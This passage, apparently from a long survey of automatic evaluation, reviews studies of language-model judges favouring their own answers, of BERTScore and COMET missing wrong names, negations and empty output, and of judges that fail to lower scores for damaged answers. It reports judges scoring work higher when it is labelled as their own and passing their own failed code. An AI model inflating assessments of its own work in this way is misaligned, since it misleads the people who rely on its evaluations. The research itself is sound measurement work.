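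Having the judge reason for longer didn't reduce its preference for its own answers. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92% at the highest, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63 (1.14 to 2.25).

### Matching one wrong answer with another

Pairwise judging also needs a baseline. Suppose a judge gets a maths question wrong and then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one. A judge that couldn't solve the problem may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote them, but earlier studies counted each vote for the judge's own answer as harmful self-preference.

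Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore swapped the judge's answer for one from another model that had also lost to the same opponent. Write $v_{\text{own}}(x)$ for the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the better one on question x, and $v_{\text{other}}(x)$ for the probability that it votes for the other model's losing answer over the same better one. The excess is

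$$\Delta(x)=v_{\text{own}}(x)-v_{\text{other}}(x)$$

averaged over the questions on which the judge's answer was worse. The table gives five of their results. The middle column is the first column minus the published excess.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
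| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Most of the apparent self-preference disappears, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. The abstract can be read to mean that the results that stay significant account for 89.6% of the effect. According to the introduction and conclusion, 89.6% is the part that disappears, and the full table of results supports this. The figure is the average reduction over 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the four on news summaries. It isn't strictly a share of the effect, because a reduction can exceed 100% when the excess turns negative. However, a simpler calculation over the same 50 combinations gives nearly the same answer. On average,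 judges voted for their own worse answer 39% of the time and the excess was about 5 points, so about 88% disappears.

The abstract's other figure, that 51% of "examples" stay significant, refers to whole tests. By the table it is 28 of 54, or 52%.

The starting figure of 39% is a poor measure of bias, because a judge that flipped a coin would vote for its own worse answer half the time without favouring any model. Most of the drop from that figure is therefore ordinary error, which Pombal and colleagues' ratio already accounts for by dividing by the judge's errors on other models' answers. Qwen2.5-72B's result on MMLU is 1.45 as a ratio (62.0/42.7), and GPT-5's result on code is 36 points as an excess.

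The remaining bias is concentrated in certain judges. On MMLU, the excess rises with each larger Qwen2.5 model, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion, with 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 at the sizes in between. The largest model got only 50 questions wrong, but the trend is hard to dismiss.

Roytburg and colleagues also ran the comparison using only matched answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's. This addresses the worry about repeated misreadings, because a judge that treats the wrong conclusion as correct should rate both answers equally. Averaged over maths, code and multiple choice, the excess was 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. The other eight judges showed no excess. Those three judges seem to have favoured something in the wording or reasoning of their own answers.

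The weak point is the matching, which only ensures that both answers lost, though one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. This could explain the odd result that GPT-4 seems biased against its own news summaries. They were matched with possibly better summaries from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and GPT-5 decided which summaries counted as worse.

### Ranking the same medical answers

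Ansari and colleagues tested much newer judges. Eight models answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. For an answer written by model j, their measure is the average rank from the seven outside judges minus the rank from j itself:

$$D_j=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j}r_k-r_j$$

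Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means the model placed its own answer higher than the others did. The average was 1.22 places (1.18 to 1.26), and the value was positive for all eight judges. The two columns of ranks below are calculated from the published win rates and differences.

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the others | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
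| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 (2.84–3.04) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 (2.12–2.33) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 (1.16–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 (0.92–1.02) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 (0.61–0.85) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 (0.58–0.79) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 (0.53–0.76) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 (0.23–0.42) |

The differences aren't fully comparable. Claude Opus 5 put itself first almost every time, but the other judges already ranked it second on average, so it couldn't have gained much more than one place. A low-ranked model, on the other hand, could appear to favour itself just by judging carelessly. A judge that ranked at random would give each answer an average rank of 4.5, which is 2.5 places better than the others ranked Qwen3.8-27B's answers. Neither problem affects GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges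 ranked its answers close to average.

Rubric scores and ranks can suggest opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than outside judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A strict judge can give its own answers low scores and still favour them if it lowers the scores of other answers by more. Ansari and colleagues therefore treat ranks as their main measure.

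Consultations with a simulated patient gave smaller differences of 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how many turns the judges saw. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found the same pattern in image captions. After they adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's average score, all twelve judges favoured their own captions.

### Bias or consistent taste?

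Comparing how different judges rank the same answer rules out the explanation that a model's answers are better by everyone's standard. But the model may still write to the standard it judges by. Suppose two editors each write a report, and one values brevity while the other values detail. Each ranks their own report first, so each report is ranked one place higher by its author than by the other editor. Both would keep their rankings if they learned that a stranger had written the two reports.

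Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 100 questions without giving the judges any criteria, and the average difference was 1.26 places. This shows their five criteria didn't cause the difference. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a judge without a rubric applies its own standards. A comparison with doctors' opinions would help show whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrates its own answers or the other seven judges underrate them, but the physician review is unfinished.

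Awuni and colleagues did estimate the family effect with and without a control for human opinion, using a subset of answer pairs on which two annotators had agreed. The effect was 0.370 in log-odds without the control and 0.382 with it. It should have shrunk if the judges had favoured answers from related models because people also found those answers better. A taste shared by the judge and its related models could still produce the effect. The human evidence is also noisy, since the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

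*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, repeated this 30 times, and then scored all the resulting sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had picked them. No model wrote anything, so writing style couldn't affect the scores. The models' selections still differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time. If models judge by the same standard they use to choose, they should have preferred their own sets.

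After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the general quality of each model's selections, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points (−0.05 to 0.06), excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Including those two raised the average to 0.18, although a statistical model that let the effect vary by judge showed no significant average effect. Self-preference varied a lot between judges, so an average near zero doesn't mean that each judge was impartial.

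This is evidence against the idea that a preference for certain content is enough to make judges favour their own answers, at least in this unusual task. Judges may still prefer certain wording, layout or ways of arguing. The design removes these features, but they are present in the medical answers. The medical result is therefore best read as showing that the choice of judge strongly affects a model's rank. It doesn't establish that the favouritism is undeserved, whereas a judge passing a program that fails its test does.

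The three results are compatible because each makes a different comparison. Roytburg and colleagues removed errors that a judge would make on anyone's answer, which the other two measures never counted as bias. The rank measure includes differences in taste, which the code tests exclude. The studies also used different judges. The largest effects on code and in medicine came from GPT-5 and the two GPT-5.6 models, while the only OpenAI judges in Roytburg and colleagues' main results were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judging news summaries.

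### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues found that a judge scored selections higher when told they were its own, an effect that a preference for the content can't explain. They took pairs of selections, one made by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally when it didn't know the source. They then presented each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

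All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with its unlabelled scores, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own by 0.28 points and did not change those for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's by 0.34 points and did not change those for work labelled as its own. Six judges both raised the former and lowered the latter. A repeat with research proposals found a smaller rise in the overall score, 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and a slight fall in the feasibility score.

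When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on one set of news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on the other set of articles or when Llama 2 was the judge.

Real model names had a different effect in the medical study. Showing them on 200 questions reduced the average self-preference from 1.24 places to 1.15, a change of −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.04). One possible reason is that a judge may not recognise its own name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Names also carry reputations, and Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores from three commercial judges and "Gemini" lowered them.

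Removing authorship labels is still sensible, particularly when a model reviews a draft that the prompt identifies as its own. But it won't do much to reduce the preference judges show for their own unlabelled answers, which accounted for nearly all of the effect in the medical study.

### Panels of judges

The usual remedy is to combine judges from several families. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges. On code, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 when GPT-5 judged alone to 4.18 (3.64 to 4.69) with the panel. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs fell from 1.78 to 1.29 (1.11 to 1.48). On IFEval, most ratios also fell, but none of the changes was clearly different from zero.

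The remaining 4.18 may not be self-preference. GPT-5 had one vote in five, so at least two other judges had to agree before the panel marked a failed test as passed. The panel's ratio was 0.41 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.48 for Llama 4 Maverick, the two weakest of the five at programming, and 0.95 for Qwen3-235B. The ratio rose roughly with the model's ability, as it would if strong models' mistakes were harder for every judge to detect. Majority voting doesn't remove errors that most of the judges share, and even on tests that every model's program had failed, the judges agreed more than chance would predict about which ones to pass.

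Averaging ranks across judges leaves some of the bias in place. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rank from all eight judges was 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5's 4.39. Leaving out each model's ranking of itself, one of the eight, reverses the order, with about 4.7 for Sol and 4.5 for Sonnet.

Leaving out self-judgments is an easy improvement, and Awuni and colleagues' results are a reason to leave out judges from the same model family too. They report that a panel's make-up changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced between families. Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias in caption scores by combining several judges, weighted to keep the result close to human ratings.

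## Wrong facts, wrong language and empty output in similarity and trained metrics

BERTScore and COMET can give an incorrect translation almost the same score as a correct one. BERTScore averages similarity over all the words in a text, so one wrong word may barely change the score even if it makes a whole sentence false.

### One wrong word in ten

The table gives BERTScore's results for three translations compared with the ten-word reference "The minister flew to Oslo on Monday for budget talks." For simplicity, identical words have a cosine of 1, and the other cosines are invented but plausible, such as 0.80 for "Oslo" and "Madrid".

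| Translation | Recall | Precision | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister flew to Madrid on Monday for budget talks. | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| The minister did not fly to Oslo on Monday for budget talks. | 0.990 | 0.925 | 0.956 |
| On Monday the minister travelled to Oslo to discuss the budget. | 0.915 | 0.959 | 0.937 |

In the first row, nine matches of 1.00 and one of 0.80 average 0.98. City names tend to have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, and the same is true of numbers. In the second row, every word of the reference still has a close match, so recall hardly changes. Precision falls only because "did" and "not" have no counterpart. The third translation is the only correct one, but it scores lowest because more of its words differ from the reference.

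Weighting words by rarity increases the penalty for a wrong city name, because names are rare, but reduces it for a wrongly added "not", which is one of the most common words in English.

COMET compresses each text into a single embedding, and one changed word may move that embedding only slightly. Its final layers can learn to react strongly to such a small shift only if the training data contain enough wrong names and negations that human raters scored low.

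### Early tests of names, numbers and negations

In 2021, Sai and colleagues found that BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore (another embedding metric) penalised negations, antonyms, changed names and changed numbers in translations much less than human annotators did, although all three were among the metrics that agreed best with people. Most metrics for machine-written questions also missed changed names, and a leading metric for image captions missed changes of gender.

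BLEURT and MoverScore detected jumbled words, which BERTScore missed, but BLEURT was worse than the other two at accepting a harmless change from "2 hours" to "two hours".

Part of the shortfall may arise because BERTScore's raw scores occupy a narrow range. The test compares the drop in a metric's score with the human penalty, so a metric with a narrow range could lower its score for every false sentence and still appear to penalise false sentences too little.

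In 2022, He and colleagues tested a more gradual loss of meaning. They hid one randomly chosen word of a good translation, replaced it with one of RoBERTa's top ten predictions for the gap, and repeated this with other words. The translation stayed fluent, but its meaning drifted because RoBERTa had no access to the source.

The reference-free version of COMET failed this test, the only failure by any metric in the tests on WMT translations. One sentence said that the Greens and the SPD, a German party, blamed the state government for shared responsibility. The rewritten version said that "Greens and others blamed the federal government for its failure", and its score was 18.6% higher. In another example, a security service that monitored a curfew became a force that enforced the laws, which raised the score by 3%. The scores probably rose because the rewriting replaced stiff phrases with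 more natural ones, and the metric responded to the fluency but not to the change in meaning. Ordinary COMET, which also uses a reference, passed the test.

BERTScore passed too, but He and colleagues found individual errors that it missed. They wrote a program that tried deleting or replacing each word and kept the change that gave the highest BERTScore. Changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised one sentence's score by 0.28%, and changing "He" to "They" raised another's by 0.17%. When they turned these patterns into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, BERTScore did not consistently miss the resulting errors.

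### Seven ways to damage a reference

REBEAL, the newest large test, damages the reference instead of the translation. Kim and colleagues started from human-edited translations of 705 English passages into German, Chinese and Korean. The table gives the violation rate, which is the share of translations that score higher with the damaged reference. It covers BERTScore and two metrics trained on human ratings, xCOMET-XXL (a large successor to COMET) and MetricX-24-XXL (the predecessor of MetricX-25).

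| Damage to the reference | BERTScore | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos: characters reversed or deleted | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Pieces of the source left untranslated | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A translation into a third language | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| A neighbouring passage instead of the right one | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A neighbouring passage added at the end | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
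| Negation added or removed | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Names replaced with other names | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

BERTScore reacted to almost everything except swapped names. Negations lowered its score, as they should, but only by 0.011 on average, compared with 0.094 for typos, which affected 30 to 90% of the reference. This fits the ten-word example, where the penalty depends on how many words change rather than how much the meaning changes.

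The violation rate of 0.95 for swapped names is harder to believe. A metric insensitive to names would give a translation nearly the same score with either reference, but BERTScore rose by an average of 0.037 with the swapped-name reference. chrF, which counts shared runs of characters and scores from 0 to 100, rose by 43 points. Swapping a few names can't plausibly make a reference that much more similar to a translation. In a published German example, the reference with the swapped name also has a different verb and a different word for "about".

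chrF's gain also shrank as the number of wrong names rose, from 49 points in the references with the fewest names to 33 in those with the most, which suggests that the wrong names did not cause the gain. The most likely explanation is that the swapped references came from texts worded more like the scored translations than the clean references were, and that each wrong name then lowered the score a little. If so, 0.95 greatly overstates how often BERTScore misses a wrong name.

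Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no metric detects swapped names is too harsh on the trained metrics, whose average scores fell when the names were wrong. From the fewest swapped names to the most, the violation rate fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for xCOMET-XXL and from 0.30 to 0.12 for MetricX-24-XXL. The case with the fewest swapped names is more realistic, because 87% of real references with an annotated name error have exactly one. If the swapped references did have more favourable wording, the true rates of missed names are probably lower than these.

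A low violation rate isn't always good either. Damaging the reference doesn't make the translation worse, so an ideal metric that uses the source would barely change its score. chrF lost 40 points when the reference was in a third language, which counts as a success in this test even though the translation was as good as before. The rates are therefore better evidence of whether a metric detects a mismatch than of whether its final score is right.

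The damage also changed how the metrics ranked systems. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems, giving 36 pairs. Swapped names reversed the order of five to seven pairs under BERTScore, depending on the language, and one to three under the two trained metrics. References in a third language reversed at most one pair under BERTScore but three or four under the trained metrics. These counts don't show whether the systems in the reversed pairs had nearly equal scores before the damage.

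### When the reference is worse than the translation

Damaged references matter more now that human translations are often not the best available. WMT's professional annotators rate the human reference along with the machine translations, without assuming it is correct. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of the six language pairs that Kim and colleagues examined, but none came first in 2024. In the table, lower error scores are better.

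| Language pair, 2024 | Best system | Its error score | Reference's error score | Reference's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Dubformer | 1.69 | 1.96 and 2.23 (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| English–Spanish | GPT-4 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 8th of 15 |
| Japanese–Chinese | Claude 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 2nd of 15 |

Across the three years, annotators found at least one error in 19 to 87% of reference passages, depending on the language pair. Some of that variation comes from differences in how strict the annotators were. Many of the errors concern style, but some are factual. Name errors make up 3 to 15% of the errors in references in the three datasets that list them separately.

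A reference-based metric treats every difference from the reference as a possible fault. Suppose the source has "Oslo" and the reference wrongly has "Madrid". Using the scores from the earlier example, the correct translation would get 0.98, and one that repeated the mistake would get 1.00. When systems are better than the reference, similarity to it can't measure how much better they are, and a system that reproduces the reference's errors gets the highest score.

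References are still useful, though. The 2025 WMT evaluation covered 16 language pairs, 14 of them with references. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that BERTScore, chrF and a similar metric called YiSi-1 took the top three places for scoring individual passages. Metrics based on large language models were better at ranking whole systems. Lavie and colleagues call the success of the older metrics surprising and can't yet fully explain it. One possibility is that a reference helps most in languages where the trained metrics are weak, such as Bhojpuri.

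An obvious safeguard is to combine a reference-based score with a reference-free one. Kim and colleagues tried three ways of doing this for swapped names:

- **Averaging the two scores** can't reduce violations, because the reference-free score is the same for both references and cancels out of the comparison.
- **Taking the lower score** reduced xCOMET-XXL's violation rate from 0.38 to 0.21, but it did so by ignoring the reference in 55 to 80% of passages.
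- **Treating a large disagreement as a warning** worked well for untranslated pieces and for neighbouring passages. For swapped names under xCOMET-XXL, it was no better than guessing.

They recommend training metrics to check that names in the translation match the source. Until then, reporting both scores at least exposes some bad references.

### Empty translations and the wrong language

The trained metrics tolerate a reference in a third language, which is harmless, but they also tolerate a translation in the wrong language. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Remedy-R* with MSLC24, a set of unusual translations, to which they added 50 sentences unrelated to their sources. They compared existing metrics with their own, Remedy-R, which writes a short analysis of accuracy, fluency and completeness before giving a score from 0 to 100.

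The table shows average scores as percentages. MetricX-24-XXL scores range from −25 to 0 and are converted proportionally to percentages here. All the metrics had references except GEMBA-ESA, a prompt that asks GPT-4 to mark errors and then give a score.

| Metric | Empty translation | Wrong language | Mixed languages | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 57.0 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 45.2 |
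| xCOMET | 73.8 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 20.3 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 61.6 | 87.8 | 59.7 | 3.4 |
| GEMBA-ESA | 14.0 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 1.3 |
| Remedy-R 7B | 1.0 | 43.7 | 60.6 | 1.5 |
| Remedy-R 14B | 0.0 | 14.6 | 37.6 | 0.6 |
| Remedy-R 32B | 0.0 | 8.3 | 46.0 | 1.3 |

The metrics' scales aren't equivalent, but an empty translation should score near the bottom of any of them. xCOMET gave it 73.8%, more than three times its score for unrelated text. Tan and colleagues did expect moderately high scores for mixed-language translations, because these keep the meaning of the source.

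A model like xCOMET must output a score for any input, even kinds that were rare in training. Tan and colleagues say that xCOMET's and MetricX-24's training included artificial examples of empty or invented translations, so such examples evidently don't guarantee a sensible score. They may help with some errors, since MetricX's training also included artificial examples of fluent but unrelated text, and MetricX-24-XXL gave unrelated text only 3.4%.

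COMET can miss output in the wrong language because its input has no label for the language the user requested, so it can infer that language only from the reference. Remedy-R's prompt names the source and target languages. Juraska and colleagues added language labels to the input of MetricX-25, including the country for languages with several major dialects. They wanted the metric to recognise when leaving text untranslated is appropriate, as it can be between two dialects.

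The larger Remedy-R models did much better than the trained scoring models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning in words because the metrics also differ in their underlying models, training and instructions. Remedy-R 7B also writes an analysis, yet it scored wrong-language translations at 43.7% and untranslated copies of the source even higher. Writing out a verdict doesn't guarantee that a metric will catch factual errors either, since prompted judges also miss them.

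Remedy-R was robust but somewhat less accurate on single passages than the 2022 version of MetricX-XXL. On WMT's 2022 data, the 32B Remedy-R model had an accuracy of 55.2% on single passages, compared with 58.8% for MetricX-XXL. It did better at comparing systems, ordering 91.6% of pairs as people did, compared with 85.0% for MetricX-XXL. Users of other metrics can avoid the worst cases with a simple program that rejects empty translations and checks the language before scoring.

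### Challenge sets at WMT

MSLC24 is one of many *challenge sets*, collections of difficult examples that researchers submit to the annual WMT evaluation. WMT organises the work in three rounds. First, teams called "Breakers" write examples that current metrics might get wrong. The metrics' developers, called "Builders", then score these examples without knowing the right answers. Finally, the Breakers analyse the results.

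Lavie and colleagues report that the 2025 challenge sets exposed four major weaknesses: metrics accepted fluent but irrelevant content, showed systematic gender bias, behaved erratically on very poor or unusual translations, and agreed poorly with human judgments in low-resource languages (those with little training data). The first weakness persists even though developers such as Juraska and colleagues train their metrics to avoid it. Juraska and colleagues note that most of the 2025 sets came without references, so the sets reveal more about reference-free metrics than about BERTScore.

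For 2026, WMT invited challenge sets for three tasks: marking errors, predicting quality scores and identifying passages with no errors. The third task is hard for a metric that averages over words, because a single wrong name means the passage contains an error, however many other words are correct.

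## Quality drops that language-model judges do not penalise

A wrong name can have little effect on BERTScore because the metric averages over words. A prompted judge scores the text as a whole, so it can give the error more weight, but only if it detects the error, rates it as serious and then outputs a lower score.

In 2024, Doddapaneni and colleagues tested whether language-model judges penalise drops in quality. Their test set, FBI, contains 1,884 answers with introduced errors that students had confirmed and 516 with harmless changes. The errors included misspellings, missing facts, ignored formatting instructions and wrong formulas.

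The five judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Prometheus 2, a model trained for judging. All are now old, so the results are mainly useful for showing which kinds of damage judges miss and how much the prompt matters.

The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo failed to lower its score for a damaged answer. It scored each answer without seeing the other version. Higher values are better in the last column.

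| Prompt | Long-form writing | Facts | Following instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits, score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 83% |
| Explanation, then score | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| Named criterion and rubric | 86% | 76% | 77% | 37% | 97% |

GPT-4-Turbo did best when it had to explain its score but had no rubric, and even then it missed 48% of the damage. With the same prompt, Claude 3 Opus missed 74% of the damage to long-form answers and Llama missed 86%.

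Omissions and ordering errors were especially hard to catch. Given a named criterion and a rubric, GPT-4-Turbo lowered its score for 1 of the 69 answers that had lost an essential fact, and for none of the 71 with events or steps out of order. An answer that omits a fact can still read well, and to notice the omission the judge has to know what the answer should contain.

Showing the judge both versions side by side didn't help much. With the best pairwise prompt, which named the quality to compare, GPT-4-Turbo failed to pick the original in 48% of pairs. In most of these failures, it rated the two answers equally good or changed its verdict when their order changed. Outside one category, it chose the damaged copy in both orders in only 5 of 1,803 pairs. The exception was answers with unwarranted assumptions added, where it preferred the altered version in 62 of 81 pairs. Either the judge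 counted the assumptions as helpful detail, or some of those answers weren't worse than the originals.

### Rubrics and stability

The judge missed more quality drops with either rubric prompt than with the plain prompts. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that extra criteria may make an evaluation more thorough without helping the judge find subtle errors.

The last column of the table suggests another reading, that the rubric made the judge's scores move less for harmless and damaging edits alike. The judge changed its score on 29% of harmless edits when the prompt asked for an explanation, but on only 3% when the prompt gave a criterion and a rubric. Its detection rates over all the damage were 51% with the explanation prompt and 31% with the rubric prompt. Subtracting the reactions to harmless edits leaves 22 points for the explanation prompt and 28 for the rubric prompt. This comparison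 is rough because the harmless edits cover a different mix of answers, but it gives no reason to think that the rubric made the judge worse at telling damage from harmless change.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a judge should get two separate scores. S is the share of harmless edits that leave its verdict unchanged, and R is the share of meaning-changing edits that alter it. Averaging the two would not distinguish a judge that never changes its verdict from one that changes it after every edit.

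Chen and colleagues measured S and R for seven judges, mostly small or cheap models, that had to decide whether a scientific statement claims more than its evidence supports. The meaning-changing edits made a statement too broad, for example by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins, or too confident. Three people checked whether each edit had that effect. Chen and colleagues then set each judge's pass mark so that S was at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, 0.093.

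The judges caught 45% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21% of those that removed a hedge, such as changing "may improve" to "improves". Overclaiming is a subtle fault, so these rates probably don't apply to wrong names or sums. Still, they show that a judge can pass nearly every invariance test while missing most of the errors it is meant to detect.

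A rubric also helps only if the judge applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench in which a language model reversed the meaning of the criterion while the answer stayed the same. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. Some unchanged verdicts may be right, because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails a criterion that asks for advice to see one and also fails a criterion that asks for advice not to. But such cases seem unlikely to explain most of the unchanged verdicts.

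### Errors that the judge names but doesn't score

A judge's explanation sometimes mentions a mistake that its score does not reflect. Doddapaneni and colleagues took the cases in which GPT-4-Turbo had scored a damaged answer no lower than the original, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether the explanation mentioned a mistake. With the plain prompt, 140 of 904 explanations (about 15%) did. The share was similar when the prompt included a criterion and a rubric. The true figure could be lower, because GPT-3.5-Turbo may also have counted explanations that mentioned a mistake other than the one introduced.

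A coarse scale is one reason a judge might detect an error without changing the score. The rubric prompts in FBI allowed only scores of 1, 2 or 3. Suppose a judge would place an answer at 97% of the available range and its damaged copy at 88%. On a scale from 1 to 3, these are 2.94 and 2.76, which both round to 3. On a scale from 1 to 10, they are 9.73 and 8.92, which round to 10 and 9.

When Doddapaneni and colleagues widened the rubric scale from three points to five, detection improved only slightly. This suggests that the three-point scale was a minor part of the problem, at least for GPT-4-Turbo.

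A finer scoring scale doesn't help if the judge gives almost every text the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had Mistral Small 3.2 score 300 machine-learning research proposals. It gave 93% of them the same score, though it wrote a different, specific justification for each. Its scores for 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals differed by only 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 for the previous version of the model. When the prompt asked for a list of defects instead of a score, the number of defects listed differed between the two groups by 0.55 standard deviations. These figures are uncertain because there were so few proposals, but the model could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't reflect. It didn't have this problem when scoring code reviews.

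Finer scales may also reduce agreement between judges. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that three judges gave the same score to 40% of 30 samples on a five-point scale, but to only 13% on a ten-point scale. Much of this drop is expected because judges have more scores to choose from. Three judges scoring at random would all agree 4% of the time with five options and 1% with ten. The typical spread between the judges, as a share of the scale, rose only from 0.073 to 0.088.

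*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six language-model judges with twelve people on 150 items. The models and people agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5 and least closely on a scale from 0 to 10. But both could give fractional scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about rounding, and it measured agreement rather than error detection. A developer who cares about small errors would do better to test several scales on damaged examples from their own task than to adopt the 0-to-5 scale on this evidence.

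Another option is to have the judge identify the error and use a fixed rule to convert it into a score. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tests this by comparing rules for selecting answers to open-ended questions. When the judges scored answers out of five, their systematic error was in the opposite direction to the human result in 29 of 48 comparisons with DeepSeek and 21 with MiniMax M3.1 Flash. When the same models only chose an error category and a table supplied the score, this happened in 4 comparisons with each model.

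### What a reference adds

With the original answer as a reference, GPT-4-Turbo's published failure rate on FBI fell to 26% for long-form writing, 11% for facts, 49% for instructions and 4% for reasoning. These figures aren't comparable with those in the first table, because the definition of failure changed. The original answer no longer had a score, so Doddapaneni and colleagues counted a failure only if the damaged answer got a perfect 10.

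Of the 528 damaged long-form answers, 136 got a 10 and another 215 got a 9. If the judge would also have given the originals a 9, those 215 would be failures under the earlier definition, and the failure rate would be 66% instead of 26%. A harsh judge also does well on this measure. Llama gave a 10 to only 3% of the damaged long-form answers, but also to only 13% of the harmlessly altered answers.

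The individual scores still suggest that the reference helped GPT-4-Turbo detect errors in facts and sums. It gave a 10 to 63% of the answers with harmless changes, but a score below 8 to 76 of the 91 answers with a reversed fact and 419 of the 494 with faulty reasoning. It usually missed errors in order, giving a 9 or 10 to 68 of the 71 answers with events or steps out of order.

A reference answer is less useful when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared giving the judge a reference answer with giving it the source material the answer had to respect. In one of their examples, an assistant replied that its three source passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a price range. A judge given only this cautious reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it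 flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. On a collection of claims with source texts, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but showing a judge the source improved its accuracy more than paying for a more expensive judge did.

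When checking news summaries, a judge that saw a correct reference summary but not the article had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than the 0.565 for a judge that saw only the summary under test. Giving the judge the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. The judge probably treated legitimate differences from the reference as mistakes.

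On factual questions too, a judge that is given a reference can miss few errors but still reject correct answers if the reference is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, a judge that compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted only 5 but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out correct answers.

### MAWILE's results for newer judges

In September 2026 Hassell and colleagues published results for three more recent judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the small Gemma 3 4B. On MT-Bench, the judge scores a conversation from 1 to 10. On Search Arena, it picks the better of two answers that draw on web searches. On GSM8K, it passes or fails a solution to a school maths problem.

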